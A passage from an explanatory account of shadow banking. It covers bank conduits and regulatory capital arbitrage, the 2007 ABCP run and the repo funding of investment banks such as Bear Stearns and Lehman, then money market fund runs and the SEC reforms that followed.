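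American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which set minimum capital against total assets, without risk weights. The 2004 exclusion did not apply to it, so banks looked for a way to avoid consolidation. Under FIN 46, whoever bore most of a conduit's *expected* loss had to consolidate it. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss in default. This was tiny for highly rated assets, so a bank could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the first $1 million of losses on $1 billion of assets, and the investor then bore most of the expected loss. If the assets lost $100 million, the investor lost $1 million and the bank lost $99 million. Most large American banks sold such notes. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

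### The evidence for arbitrage

Acharya and colleagues tested whether capital rules explained why the conduits existed. They collected Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and matched the conduits to their sponsors' accounts. Market participants told them that the reports covered effectively all conduits.

The type of guarantee banks chose suggests that they used conduits partly to reduce their capital charges. Conduits also met money market funds' demand for safe short-term assets and gave companies a cheap way to borrow against unpaid invoices, which would have been reasons to set them up under any capital rule. But a full credit guarantee would have served those purposes just as well, and investors treated paper with credit and liquidity guarantees much alike during the 2007 run. The main difference for a bank was the capital charge, and commercial banks overwhelmingly chose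 liquidity guarantees, which carried the lower charge. Sponsors under other capital regimes used credit guarantees more often.

The authors then examined which banks used conduits most, in a sample of 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets, from 2000 to 2006. Liquidity-guaranteed paper averaged 25.2% of a bank's equity. An equity-to-assets ratio 2.6 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) was associated with exposure higher by about 10% of equity. The relationship with the regulatory capital ratio was much weaker and statistically insignificant. The authors expected this, because moving loans into a conduit improves a bank's regulatory ratio, so the bank no longer looks short of capital.

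They found no relationship between bank equity and paper with full credit guarantees, which saved no capital. This supports their explanation, but not firmly, because such paper averaged only 1.8% of bank equity and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect that would be large relative to that amount.

The timing is also consistent with regulatory arbitrage. Asset-backed commercial paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and picked up again in late 2004. Banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The 2004 rule required $8 million of capital for each $1 billion of this paper, but it also removed the threat of an $80 million requirement. The housing boom helped too. *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) notes that conduits sponsored by non-banks, which had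 no such capital requirement to avoid, more than doubled over the same years and grew faster than the rest.

Regulators in Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and Acharya and colleagues found that no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. Most European regulators required no capital for liquidity guarantees to conduits. In January 2007, 15 German sponsors had $204 billion of commercial paper outstanding and 10 British sponsors had $196 billion. When European banks adopted international accounting standards that put conduits back in their published accounts, most regulators did not change the capital treatment.

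Two countries are a small sample, and Spanish banks also had a housing boom at home to lend into. But if capital relief was only a minor attraction, it is hard to explain why a country with several large international banks had no conduits at all. The Spanish rule did nothing to restrain the housing boom, and Spanish savings banks lost so much on domestic property that Spain needed European loans to recapitalise them in 2012.

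### The run of August 2007

Throughout 2007, American borrowers with weak credit had been defaulting on their home loans, known as subprime mortgages. On 6 August the lender American Home Mortgage went bankrupt, and its conduit delayed repaying its commercial paper. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the overnight rate on ABCP and the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

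Covitz and colleagues tracked almost 700,000 sales of paper by about 350 programmes in the American market. They counted a programme as being in a run if more than 10% of its paper fell due in a week and it sold none, and they kept counting it until it sold paper again. Before August, fewer than 5% of programmes were in a run in any week. Within weeks, more than 100 were, about a third of the total, and by December almost none of the programmes in a run were resuming sales. Outstanding paper fell by $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion by the end of the year.

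Investors paid close attention to guarantees. SIVs and securities arbitrage programmes, a type of bank conduit, each held about a quarter of their assets in highly rated private mortgage securities, but only the arbitrage programmes had full liquidity guarantees. Investors ran on the SIVs, whose paper shrank by about 80% between July and December, but were often no more likely to run on the arbitrage programmes than on other conduits.

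In August and September, though, runs also spread to programmes whose assets, sponsors and guarantees gave little reason for alarm. Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs would predict this if each investor feared that the others would leave. Covitz and colleagues mention that investors may instead have doubted whether banks could honour all their guarantees at once. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Conduits had neither deposit insurance nor direct access to central bank lending to stop such a run.

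Almost all investors in the commercial paper got their money back. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. If the underlying assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and holders of the paper lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. These loss rates are assumptions, since few banks published figures. State Street, which did, reported losses equivalent to about 23% before tax. The calculation leaves out investors in the SIVs' longer-term notes, who had less protection.

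Bank shareholders reacted quickly. Between 8 and 10 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. There had been no such difference from January to July.

### IKB and Rhineland Funding

A small sponsor could guarantee more than it could afford. IKB, a Düsseldorf bank that lent mainly to medium-sized German companies, helped launch a conduit called Rhineland Funding in 2002. The conduit bought securities backed by pools of loans, including American subprime mortgages. At the end of July 2007, IKB had promised Rhineland €8.1 billion of liquidity, according to the bank's *Restated Annual Report 2006/2007*. Its equity that March was €1.2 billion. A full 8% charge on the guarantee would have required €648 million of capital, more than half of IKB's equity.

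On 27 July 2007 other banks froze their credit lines to IKB because they expected Rhineland to draw on the guarantee. Three days later, IKB (2007) announced its rescue and said that few of the underlying loans had defaulted. KfW, a state-owned development bank that held 38% of IKB's shares, took over the entire €8.1 billion obligation.

IKB's losses kept growing, and KfW put in another €2.3 billion of capital in 2008. It sold its stake, by then 90.8% of the bank, to the American private equity firm Lone Star for €137 million. The New Bagehot Project's *Germany*, a Yale case study, puts the total cost to German taxpayers at €9.6 billion. Some of this came from securities IKB held on its own balance sheet. German authorities feared that its failure would set off a wider crisis, but the European Commission disagreed and found that the rescue had been no cheaper than liquidation.

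Capital rules made Rhineland cheap to run, but IKB's managers chose the subprime securities themselves. PwC auditors found that the bank had relied mainly on credit ratings and had not analysed its holdings closely enough. At the end of March 2007, 99.8% of Rhineland's investments had investment-grade ratings.

Like IKB, Sachsen Landesbank, a German state bank, needed a bailout, which came on 17 August. It had $1.3 billion of core capital and sponsored $12.5 billion of paper, so a full 8% charge on that paper would have taken up about 80% of its capital. Across the 30 largest sponsors, a full charge would have come to $69 billion, or 6.1% of their capital. This probably overstates the capital avoided, because much of the paper funded top-rated securities, which carried lower charges under some national rules. The risk was also unevenly spread across the sponsors, with a full charge equal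 to only 1.5% of capital at BNP Paribas.

### Citigroup takes back its SIVs

Citigroup had promised its seven SIVs much less support than IKB had promised Rhineland. According to the Daily Herald's *Citigroup will assume control of 7 structured investment vehicles*, the bank at first said it had no plans to bring them onto its books. But the SIVs could no longer sell enough commercial paper, and by 12 December 2007 Citigroup itself held $7.2 billion of the approximately $10 billion outstanding. The SIVs also owed $48 billion on longer-term notes.

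The next day Citigroup agreed to support the SIVs and took $49 billion of their assets onto its balance sheet. Sales had already reduced the SIVs' assets from $87 billion, according to Risk.net's *Citi takes $49bn SIV debt onto balance sheet*. Citigroup's stated aim was to protect the credit ratings of the SIVs' senior debt. Subprime losses were not the immediate problem, as 97% of the assets had one of Moody's two highest grades and only $51 million had any subprime exposure, all indirect, according to Risk.net's *Citi brings SIVs on to balance sheet*.

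That December Citigroup also consolidated about $25 billion of commercial paper that funded collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debt. In this case the bank did have a contractual duty. The Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* explains that it had given these vehicles "liquidity puts", which would have obliged it to supply the funding if exercised.

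### AIG's capital-relief swaps

European banks could also cut their capital requirements without moving any loans. They bought credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller covers losses on a loan in return for a regular fee. The American insurer AIG sold many of these through its financial products division, which had a French banking subsidiary, Banque AIG.

Under the 1988 accord, a loan guaranteed by a bank from an industrial country could take that bank's 20% risk weight. If a European bank held €1 billion of company loans and bought protection on them from Banque AIG, its capital requirement on the loans fell from €80 million to €16 million. The European bank usually kept the first slice of losses, so AIG would pay only if losses were exceptionally large and therefore charged a low fee.

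At the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps protecting $527 billion of the safest layers of various debt pools. Banks, mostly European, had bought about $379 billion of this protection, which AIG said was for capital relief rather than risk reduction. Unlike conduits, the swaps legally transferred some risk. But they transferred it to AIG, which did not have to hold bank capital against it, and the protection depended on AIG's ability to pay.

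Most of the damage to AIG came from its securities lending business and from swaps on mortgage-related securities, which required AIG to post more cash as those securities fell in value. The capital-relief swaps were a much larger set and did not bring AIG down, but if AIG had failed in September 2008, European banks would have lost their capital relief when new capital was hardest to raise. The Federal Reserve's initial loan of $85 billion prevented that. Banks had always expected to end many of the capital-relief swaps when the revised Basel II rules lowered the risk weights on their safer loans, and by the end of 2010 they had ended most of them.

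### How the rules changed

In June 2009 the Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced the test based on expected losses. From 2010, a company had to consolidate a vehicle if it controlled the activities that mattered most to the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. A bank that still ran a conduit and guaranteed its debt could no longer avoid consolidating it by selling a $1 million note. In January 2010 the American bank regulators abolished the 2004 exclusion and phased in the capital requirement over that year.

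The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, raised the capital requirement for guarantees to conduits that stayed off the balance sheet. Basel II had set a conversion factor of 20% for short-term liquidity guarantees. The committee raised it to 50% in 2009, matching the factor for longer guarantees, and agreed on 100% in 2014. At a 100% risk weight, the capital behind $1 billion of loans therefore rose from $16 million to $40 million and then to $80 million, the same as for loans on the balance sheet. A well-protected pool can have a much lower risk weight. New liquidity rules also required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to cover an undrawn guarantee to a conduit in full.

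SIVs disappeared, but conduits that fund companies' invoices and consumer loans survived on a smaller scale. These conduits had also held up better in the run, and their outstanding commercial paper fell by only about 10% in the second half of 2007.

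## Repo funding of securities firms

Unlike conduits, which could borrow cheaply because banks guaranteed them, America's big investment banks had no guarantor and few insured deposits. These firms, which traded and underwrote securities, relied on repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a fixed price, often the next day. This is in effect a loan secured on the securities. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) cites an estimate that the largest investment banks funded about half of their assets with repos. Securities dealers' total assets grew from less than 5% of commercial banks' assets in 1990 to nearly 25% in 2007.

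### One overnight trade

Suppose a dealer owns bonds worth $100 million and needs cash.

1. The dealer sells the bonds to a money market fund for $98 million. The $2 million gap is a 2% haircut.
2. The dealer agrees to buy the bonds back the next day for $98,013,611. The extra $13,611 is one day's interest at 5% a year.
3. The next day, the two usually renew the trade.
4. If the dealer fails, the fund sells the bonds. It loses money only if they fetch less than it is owed.

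The dealer has to find the other $2 million itself, so the haircut limits how much it can own. If it finances everything through repo, the limit is its equity divided by the haircut:

| Haircut | Assets that $2 billion of equity can carry | Assets per $1 of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 billion | $50 |
| 5% | $40 billion | $20 |
| 10% | $20 billion | $10 |

If the haircut rises from 2% to 10%, a dealer with $100 billion of bonds and $2 billion of equity must sell $80 billion of the bonds or raise $8 billion of equity. Selling in a hurry can also push down the price of the bonds. A 1% fall would halve the dealer's equity to $1 billion, enough to finance only $10 billion of bonds at a 10% haircut.

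Real dealers also issued long-term debt and did not run this close to the limit, but Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for each dollar of equity in late 2007. A haircut limits borrowing much as a capital requirement does, but lenders set it and can raise it overnight.

### Where the cash came from

In *Institutional Cash Pools and the Triffin Dilemma of the U.S. Banking System*, Pozsar (2011) attributes the rise of shadow banking to the needs of large institutional cash pools rather than to banks' wish to escape rules. Because there was too little insured or government-guaranteed paper to meet their demand, these pools lent cash through repos, holding collateral overnight and getting their cash back in the morning.

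These pools were growing. Gorton and Metrick cite research showing that the average American industrial firm's cash rose from 10.5% of its assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. Much of this money reached the repo market indirectly. Gorton and Metrick name Microsoft among companies reputed to invest in repo, but *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) found no direct repo holdings listed in Microsoft's 2007 annual report. The company did hold mutual funds, which may have lent some of its money to dealers.

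Bank rules also made repos attractive. In the early 1970s, banks could not pay interest on demand deposits or on time deposits of less than 30 days. A city treasurer with tax receipts to invest for a week could earn interest on a repo instead.

### Bankruptcy law and the SEC's voluntary programme

When an American company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from seizing collateral while the court sorts out their claims. A money market fund that lends through repo may need its cash the next day and cannot wait for the court. In 1984 Congress exempted repos on Treasury and federal agency securities from the stay, after a court had applied it to the repos of Lombard-Wall, a dealer that failed in 1982. In 2005 Congress extended the exemption to repos on mortgage loans and a wider range of mortgage securities.

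*Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) calls the exemption crucial to repo's growth. The 2005 extension probably mattered less than the original, because the 1984 law already covered Treasury and agency securities, which backed most repo lending by money market funds.

The parent companies of the five largest investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) were not subject to the Federal Reserve's rules for bank holding companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their American brokerage subsidiaries, mainly to protect customers, but had no general authority over the parents. This became a problem when the European Union required foreign financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group.

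In 2004 the SEC offered to take on that role for firms that volunteered. In return, their brokerage subsidiaries could use their own risk models to calculate capital. Critics later blamed the programme for letting the investment banks borrow far more, but several of the banks had been about as highly leveraged in the late 1990s. The programme's treatment of liquidity was a clearer weakness. The SEC expected each parent to hold enough liquid assets to survive a year without new unsecured borrowing, but assumed that the parent could still borrow against good collateral.

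### Bear Stearns in March 2008

Bear Stearns relied heavily on that assumption. During 2007 it cut its unsecured commercial paper from about $21 billion to $4 billion and increased its repo borrowing from $69 billion to $102 billion. According to figures Gorton and Metrick compiled from 2008 company accounts, Bear had pledged 54.5% of its financial instruments as collateral, the highest share of the five.

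On Monday 10 March 2008, Bear Stearns had about $18 billion of cash and liquid securities. As rumours spread about its financial health, hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily) moved their accounts to other firms, and some repo lenders refused to renew their loans even against good collateral. By Thursday evening Bear had about $2 billion left, though it still met the SEC programme's capital standard.

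The Federal Reserve lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase on Friday. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, later raised to $10. The shares had traded above $150 in early 2007, so shareholders lost nearly everything, while repo lenders got their money back. The Federal Reserve also lent about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want and recovered it with interest by 2012.

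On the day of the sale, the Federal Reserve opened a lending facility for securities dealers, which gave them a backstop previously reserved for banks. The facility did not save Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the 2004 programme because he had concluded that voluntary regulation did not work.

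### Was there a run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick argue that the whole crisis was a run on repo. Their data came from a high-quality dealer's trades with other dealers, and covered haircuts on nine classes of corporate bonds and securitised debt, but not Treasuries. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. A lender that raises a haircut withdraws cash from the borrower, much as a depositor withdraws cash from a bank. They calculate that if the market was worth $10 trillion, an average haircut of 20% would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

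Gorton and Metrick also address how losses on subprime mortgages spread to debt unrelated to housing. Top-rated securities backed by credit-card debt paid slightly less than the benchmark interbank rate in early 2007 and as much as 5.5 percentage points more during 2008. Across the securities they studied, changes in this gap followed a measure of fear about banks' solvency more closely than they followed subprime prices. They infer that lenders worried about having to seize and sell collateral if a dealer failed, though they acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation.

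The haircut index weights every class of collateral equally because no data existed on how much of each class dealers used. The weighting greatly affects the index because haircuts in 2008 averaged 0.9% on corporate bonds and 68% on a class that included all subprime securities.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured repo lending in one part of the market. They collected about 16,000 repos from the filings of the 20 largest money market fund groups and added survey data on securities lenders, which reinvest the cash they receive when they lend out shares and bonds. Together these sources covered more than half of the repo money entering shadow banking from outside. In mid-2007, only $196 billion of the repo money in their data was secured on private asset-backed securities, equal to about 4% of such securities outstanding. Part of that figure is estimated because the survey combined these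 securities with corporate bonds.

By early 2009 this lending had fallen to $14 billion. Lenders had run from that collateral, but the $182 billion decline was far smaller than the $662 billion fall in asset-backed commercial paper. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that commercial paper, with its bank guarantees, mattered more to the collapse. Their conclusion also strengthens the case for regulatory arbitrage as a cause of shadow banking's growth.

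They also dispute the $10 trillion estimate of the market's size. If a money market fund lends $1 to one dealer, which lends it to another, which lends it to a hedge fund, the repos add up to $3 but only $1 has entered the system. Even if the total is small, the damage can be concentrated. The dealers that lost the most funding, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, had relied most on private collateral. Such dealers also borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes.

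Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, used daily data on the tri-party market, where money market funds usually lend to dealers and a clearing bank holds the collateral and checks its value. The data covered more than three-quarters of tri-party activity but began in July 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed. Extra collateral, as a share of the loan, stayed flat for Treasuries and rose only from 5% to 7% for private securities. However, they found sharp increases like those in Gorton and Metrick's data in a separate survey of dealers' loans to clients such as hedge funds.

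Lehman was the exception in the tri-party market, and its lenders mostly left without first asking for much more collateral:

| September 2008 | Investors lending to Lehman | Extra collateral compared with other large dealers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 | 69 | 0.03 |
| Wednesday 10 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Friday 12 | 41 | 1.11 |
| Monday 15, bankruptcy | 16 | 4.11 |

Most of the small increase before the bankruptcy came from a shift towards weaker collateral. Lehman lost some of its funding because it was selling assets and losing hedge fund clients whose securities it had used as collateral, rather than because of a run.

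Stable haircuts are therefore poor evidence that a borrower is safe. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a theory that may explain the pattern. Tri-party agreements set haircuts in advance and the parties rarely revise them, so a nervous lender is more likely to stop lending. In the bilateral market, where the two sides settle directly, dealers negotiate haircuts for each trade, so a nervous lender can demand more collateral and keep lending.

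Copeland and Martin (2021), in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis*, estimated the size of every part of the repo market in the second half of 2008. Primary dealers, which trade directly with the Federal Reserve, reduced their repo borrowing by $798 billion, or 17%, after Lehman failed. Surprisingly, $470 billion of the fall was in repos backed by Treasuries, the safest collateral. Treasury repo grew slightly in the tri-party market but shrank in the bilateral market, where dealers also obtain particular bonds that clients want to trade. Copeland and Martin found no link between a dealer's perceived default risk and its loss of bilateral repo. They attribute much of the decline to dealers making fewer trades for clients rather than to lenders withdrawing.

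The evidence suggests that lenders ran from weak collateral and particular dealers rather than from repo as a whole. But no comparable data exist on bilateral repo amounts for 2007 and early 2008, so rising haircuts may have forced more sales by hedge funds and smaller dealers than these studies could detect.

### Hedge funds, Treasuries and central clearing

After the crisis, regulators pressed the tri-party clearing banks to reduce the loans they made to dealers during the day, between one overnight repo and the next. The Financial Stability Board recommended minimum haircuts on some loans to non-banks, but exempted loans against government bonds. Flaiszhaker (2019), in *Dissonance in Global Financial Law*, argues that the new repo standards were so much looser than the bank rules that credit would build up outside the banks. Copeland, Martin and Walker's findings weaken, at least for the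 tri-party market, the argument that minimum haircuts are needed because lenders cut haircuts in booms and raise them in panics.

Hedge funds have since become large repo borrowers against Treasuries, with well over $1 trillion outstanding by 2025. Many use the money for the basis trade, which profits from small gaps between the prices of Treasuries and Treasury futures (contracts to deliver Treasuries later at a fixed price). Suppose a fund buys $100 million of Treasuries, sells matching futures and expects to make $50,000 over three months after financing costs. With a 1% haircut, it puts up $1 million and so earns 5% in three months, not counting the cash it must set aside for the futures. Dealers often require no haircut.

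Capital rules account for part of this business. Bank-owned dealers must hold capital against even the safest assets, which makes it expensive for them to close the price gap between bonds and futures. But the gap also reflects demand from asset managers, who buy futures because these tie up less cash than bonds.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors around the world sold Treasuries to raise cash. Hedge funds sold Treasuries as the basis trade lost money and they had to put up more cash against their futures. Foreign investors and bond mutual funds also sold heavily. Dealers could not absorb all the sales. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month and offered very large repo loans. Copeland and Martin see a precedent in 2008, when Treasury repo shrank even though nobody doubted the collateral.

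In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that moves most Treasury repo into central clearing, along with many outright purchases and sales. A clearing house stands between the two sides of each trade, so a lender no longer depends on one borrower's survival. The clearing house also offsets trades against each other. A dealer that borrows $100 million from a money market fund and lends it to a hedge fund against the same bonds has two large positions today. If both trades are cleared, the positions can largely cancel out, which frees the dealer to handle more trades in a crisis.

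The clearing house also collects margin, so hedge funds could no longer count on borrowing without putting up their own money. But much of the market would then depend on the clearing house's financial strength. In February 2025 the SEC postponed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repo. In early December 2026 dealers could therefore still lend to hedge funds against Treasuries without central clearing.

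## Money market fund runs and the reforms of 2010 to 2023

Money market funds supplied much of the cash that conduits and securities dealers borrowed. The funds raised this cash by selling shares that investors could redeem on any day for exactly $1 each. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2013), in *How Safe Are Money Market Funds?*, note that these shares were together worth about as much as all the demand deposits at American commercial banks. The funds had neither deposit insurance nor a capital requirement.

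### The advantage of leaving first

Unlike a bank, a money market fund has no separate layer of equity to absorb losses, so any loss falls on investors who think of their shares as cash. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $100 of assets, and a default costs it $1. If it goes on paying $1 a share, 50 investors can take out $50. That leaves $49 for the other 50, or 98 cents each. The more investors leave, the worse it gets for the rest:

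| Shares redeemed at $1 | Assets left | Value of each remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99 | 99 cents |
| 50 | $49 | 98 cents |
| 80 | $19 | 95 cents |
| 90 | $9 | 90 cents |

If the fund paid market value instead, the first 50 investors to leave would get 99 cents each and the other 50 would still have 99 cents each. Investors would gain nothing by leaving early, as long as the fund could sell its holdings at the price it used to value them.

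US rules limit how long a fund can overpay departing investors. According to the SEC's latest rule, *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), a fund's board may cut the share price, known as breaking the buck, once the market value per share differs from $1 by more than half a cent. A 1% loss exceeds that threshold, so investors who want their full dollar have to redeem before the board acts.

Before September 2008, only one money market fund had broken the buck, a small one in 1994. When commercial paper from conduits and SIVs lost value in 2007, the funds' sponsors, the asset managers and banks that ran them, covered the losses. They had no contractual duty to do so, but a failed fund would have damaged their other business. Investors therefore had an implicit guarantee, against which sponsors held no capital.

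### Competing for yield

For most of their history, money market funds had little opportunity to take risks. They could buy only short-term, highly rated debt, and before August 2007 even the riskiest kinds paid at most 0.25 percentage points more than Treasuries. Kacperczyk and Schnabl found that this gap widened to as much as 1.25 points after the run on conduits. The average fund went from paying 0.15 points more than Treasuries to paying 0.90 points more.

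Sponsors had good reason to chase the extra yield, because they earned a fixed percentage of a fund's assets and institutional investors moved quickly to whichever fund paid most. A yield one standard deviation higher was associated with annualised asset growth of 43%.

Kacperczyk and Schnabl expected sponsors with little other business to take more risk, because they had less reputation to lose elsewhere. The data fit this, but the effect was modest. Institutional prime funds, which can hold private debt, held 3.7 percentage points more in risky assets for each standard deviation increase in their share of the sponsor's fund business. The pattern did not appear in the same sponsors' retail funds, whose investors paid less attention to yield. This makes poor risk management by some sponsors a less likely explanation.

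The rules also encouraged investors to put money into the funds. Several unregulated cash pools failed between August 2007 and August 2008, and their institutional investors moved to money market funds. Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, in the *Online Appendix to "Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds"*, attribute these inflows to the funds' tighter rules and perhaps to the expectation that sponsors would support them.

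### September 2008

The Reserve Primary Fund was the flagship of the firm that Bruce Bent and Henry Brown started in the 1970s. It had avoided commercial paper for most of its life, but by 2008 it held $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt. That was about 1.2% of its assets, which totaled $65 billion according to a passage quoted by Crane Data, a research firm that tracks the industry.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. Over two days investors asked the fund for about $40 billion. It paid out about $11 billion before its custodian bank stopped advancing cash, and on Tuesday it announced that a share was worth 97 cents. Spread across all the fund's investors, a total loss on the Lehman debt would have cost only 1.2 cents a share. But if investors with $39 billion had left at full price, the same loss would have cost the rest 3 cents a share, the amount the fund announced.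 A court later divided the remaining assets in proportion to investors' claims, and they recovered more than 99 cents on the dollar, though some waited over a year for part of their money.

The Reserve firm had no large parent to cover the loss, and investors in other funds began to doubt their own sponsors. They withdrew more than $300 billion within a few days, mostly from prime funds, while funds that held only government debt took in money.

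*Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016) studies daily flows during that month. An earlier version, *Runs on Money Market Funds*, reports that investors withdrew mainly from funds with higher yields, less liquid holdings and weaker sponsors, and from funds that served very large institutions.

The same funds were also the riskiest, so this alone would not show that investors were racing one another. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared investors in different share classes of a single fund, who owned the same portfolio but differed in how much they had to invest. The largest institutions were the quickest to act on what they expected others to do, and the researchers conclude that they left more passive institutions worse off. This is close to what one would expect from the 100-share example.

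On Friday 19 September the US Treasury said it would guarantee money market fund shares. Banks complained that an unlimited guarantee would pull deposits away from them, so the Treasury covered only balances that investors held that day. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks so that they could buy asset-backed commercial paper from the funds. It lent without recourse, so the Federal Reserve would bear the loss if the paper defaulted. It had about $150 billion of these loans outstanding within two weeks.

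The run stopped, and the Treasury never paid a claim on its guarantee. It collected about $1.2 billion in fees, and banks repaid the Federal Reserve in full. But Kacperczyk and Schnabl point out that the guarantee moved the risk of a $3 trillion industry to the government. In October 2008 Congress barred the Treasury from using the same pool of money to guarantee money market funds again.

### Liquidity minimums and the argument over capital

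In 2010 the SEC required taxable funds to hold at least 10% of their assets in cash, Treasuries or securities that would turn into cash within a day. All funds had to hold at least 30% in weekly liquid assets, which include cash, Treasuries and securities that mature within a week. The SEC also cut the maximum average maturity of a fund's holdings from 90 days to 60. A fund that held only the weekly minimum could pay out 30% of its assets in a week without selling its less liquid holdings.

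The liquidity minimums left the fixed share price in place. In 2012 SEC chairman Mary Schapiro drafted a proposal that would have made funds either let their share prices float or build a small capital buffer. Funds that chose the buffer would also have had to hold back 3% of a departing investor's balance for 30 days. This "minimum balance at risk" would have absorbed losses during that time, so investors could not escape a loss by leaving first. Three of the five commissioners opposed the proposal, and Schapiro dropped it that August. In November the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators led by the Treasury, put forward similar options, including a 3% capital buffer.

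A 3% buffer would have been more than twice the Reserve Primary Fund's Lehman loss. If equity costs six percentage points a year more than debt, as in the bank example at the start, the buffer would cost 18 cents a year on every $100. That is more than the extra 15 cents that the average fund paid over Treasuries before August 2007. The true cost would probably be lower, because capital behind such safe debt carries little risk. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) note that the economists Hanson, Scharfstein and Sunderam favoured a buffer.

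Fund companies objected that a capital buffer would take most of investors' extra yield and that holding back part of each investor's balance would make the funds useless for managing cash. The SEC largely accepted the cost argument and also reasoned that a severe enough loss could exceed any affordable buffer, so it left the buffer out of its 2013 proposal. Flaiszhaker criticises the international standards for money market funds and repo as much looser than the bank rules.

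### Floating prices and gates

The SEC's 2013 proposal had two main options, which were to let the share prices of institutional prime funds float or to keep fund prices fixed and restrict withdrawals in a crisis. The fund industry disliked floating prices because they would complicate accounting and tax for every small gain or loss, and much of it preferred the restrictions. The presidents of all 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks supported floating prices and warned that the prospect of restrictions could itself set off a run.

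In July 2014 the SEC adopted both, by three votes to two, with effect from October 2016:

- Institutional prime funds and institutional tax-exempt funds, which lend to states and cities, had to price their shares at market value, to four decimal places.
- If weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of a prime or tax-exempt fund, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals or stop them for up to 10 business days. The industry calls such a stop a gate.
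- Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise.
- Funds had to publish their weekly liquid assets on their websites every day.

Retail and government funds could keep the $1 price, and government funds did not have to adopt the fees and gates. SEC chair Mary Jo White said the restrictions would reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein, who voted against the rule, said they could give investors more reason to leave in a crisis.

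If a fund holds 35% of its assets in weekly liquid assets and uses them to pay investors who withdraw 8% of the fund, its liquid assets fall to 27% of the original total while the fund shrinks to 92%. The ratio is then 29.3%, and because that is below 30%, the board may suspend redemptions. Investors could see the ratio approach 30% on the fund's website, and a company that needed its money for wages would want to withdraw before the ratio fell that far.

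In the year before the rule took effect, about $1 trillion moved from prime funds to government funds as some investors switched and some sponsors converted whole funds. Prime funds had held 76% of taxable fund assets in January 2006, according to Kacperczyk and Schnabl. *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that all domestic funds held $4.3 trillion at the end of 2019, with 69% in government funds and 28% in prime funds.

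The rule is the most likely cause of the shift. Investors had long accepted a lower yield for government debt, but nothing else in 2016 would explain why so many moved to it just before October. The move was not regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, because the economic substance changed along with the legal form. Investors kept the fixed price by giving up private debt and some yield. Banks and companies that had borrowed from prime funds had to find money elsewhere, but the amount of private debt behind fixed-price shares fell sharply. The 2014 rule contributed more to that fall by driving investors out of prime funds than by giving the remaining funds fees and gates.

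### March 2020

The rush for cash that strained the Treasury market in March 2020 also hit prime funds. Between 11 and 24 March, investors withdrew about $100 billion from institutional prime funds open to the public, or 30% of those funds' assets. Retail prime funds lost 11% of their assets to withdrawals over the last three weeks of the month. Government funds took in $838 billion during March.

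Li and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether the possibility of a gate had made the run worse. During the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation lower lost an extra 1% of its assets a day, a third of the average daily outflow. Withdrawals sped up as funds approached the 30% trigger.

Even without gates, investors would avoid a fund that was short of cash, so the study tested whether gates had a separate effect. It found no similar effect for assets that would turn into cash within a day, which should have mattered even more to nervous investors but had no link to gates. Nor did it find that outflows accelerated near 30% in 2008, when no such trigger existed. Outflows could also have lowered the ratio, rather than the reverse, but the relationship held when the study used the amount of each fund's holdings already due to mature on a given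 day, which investors' decisions in March could not have changed.

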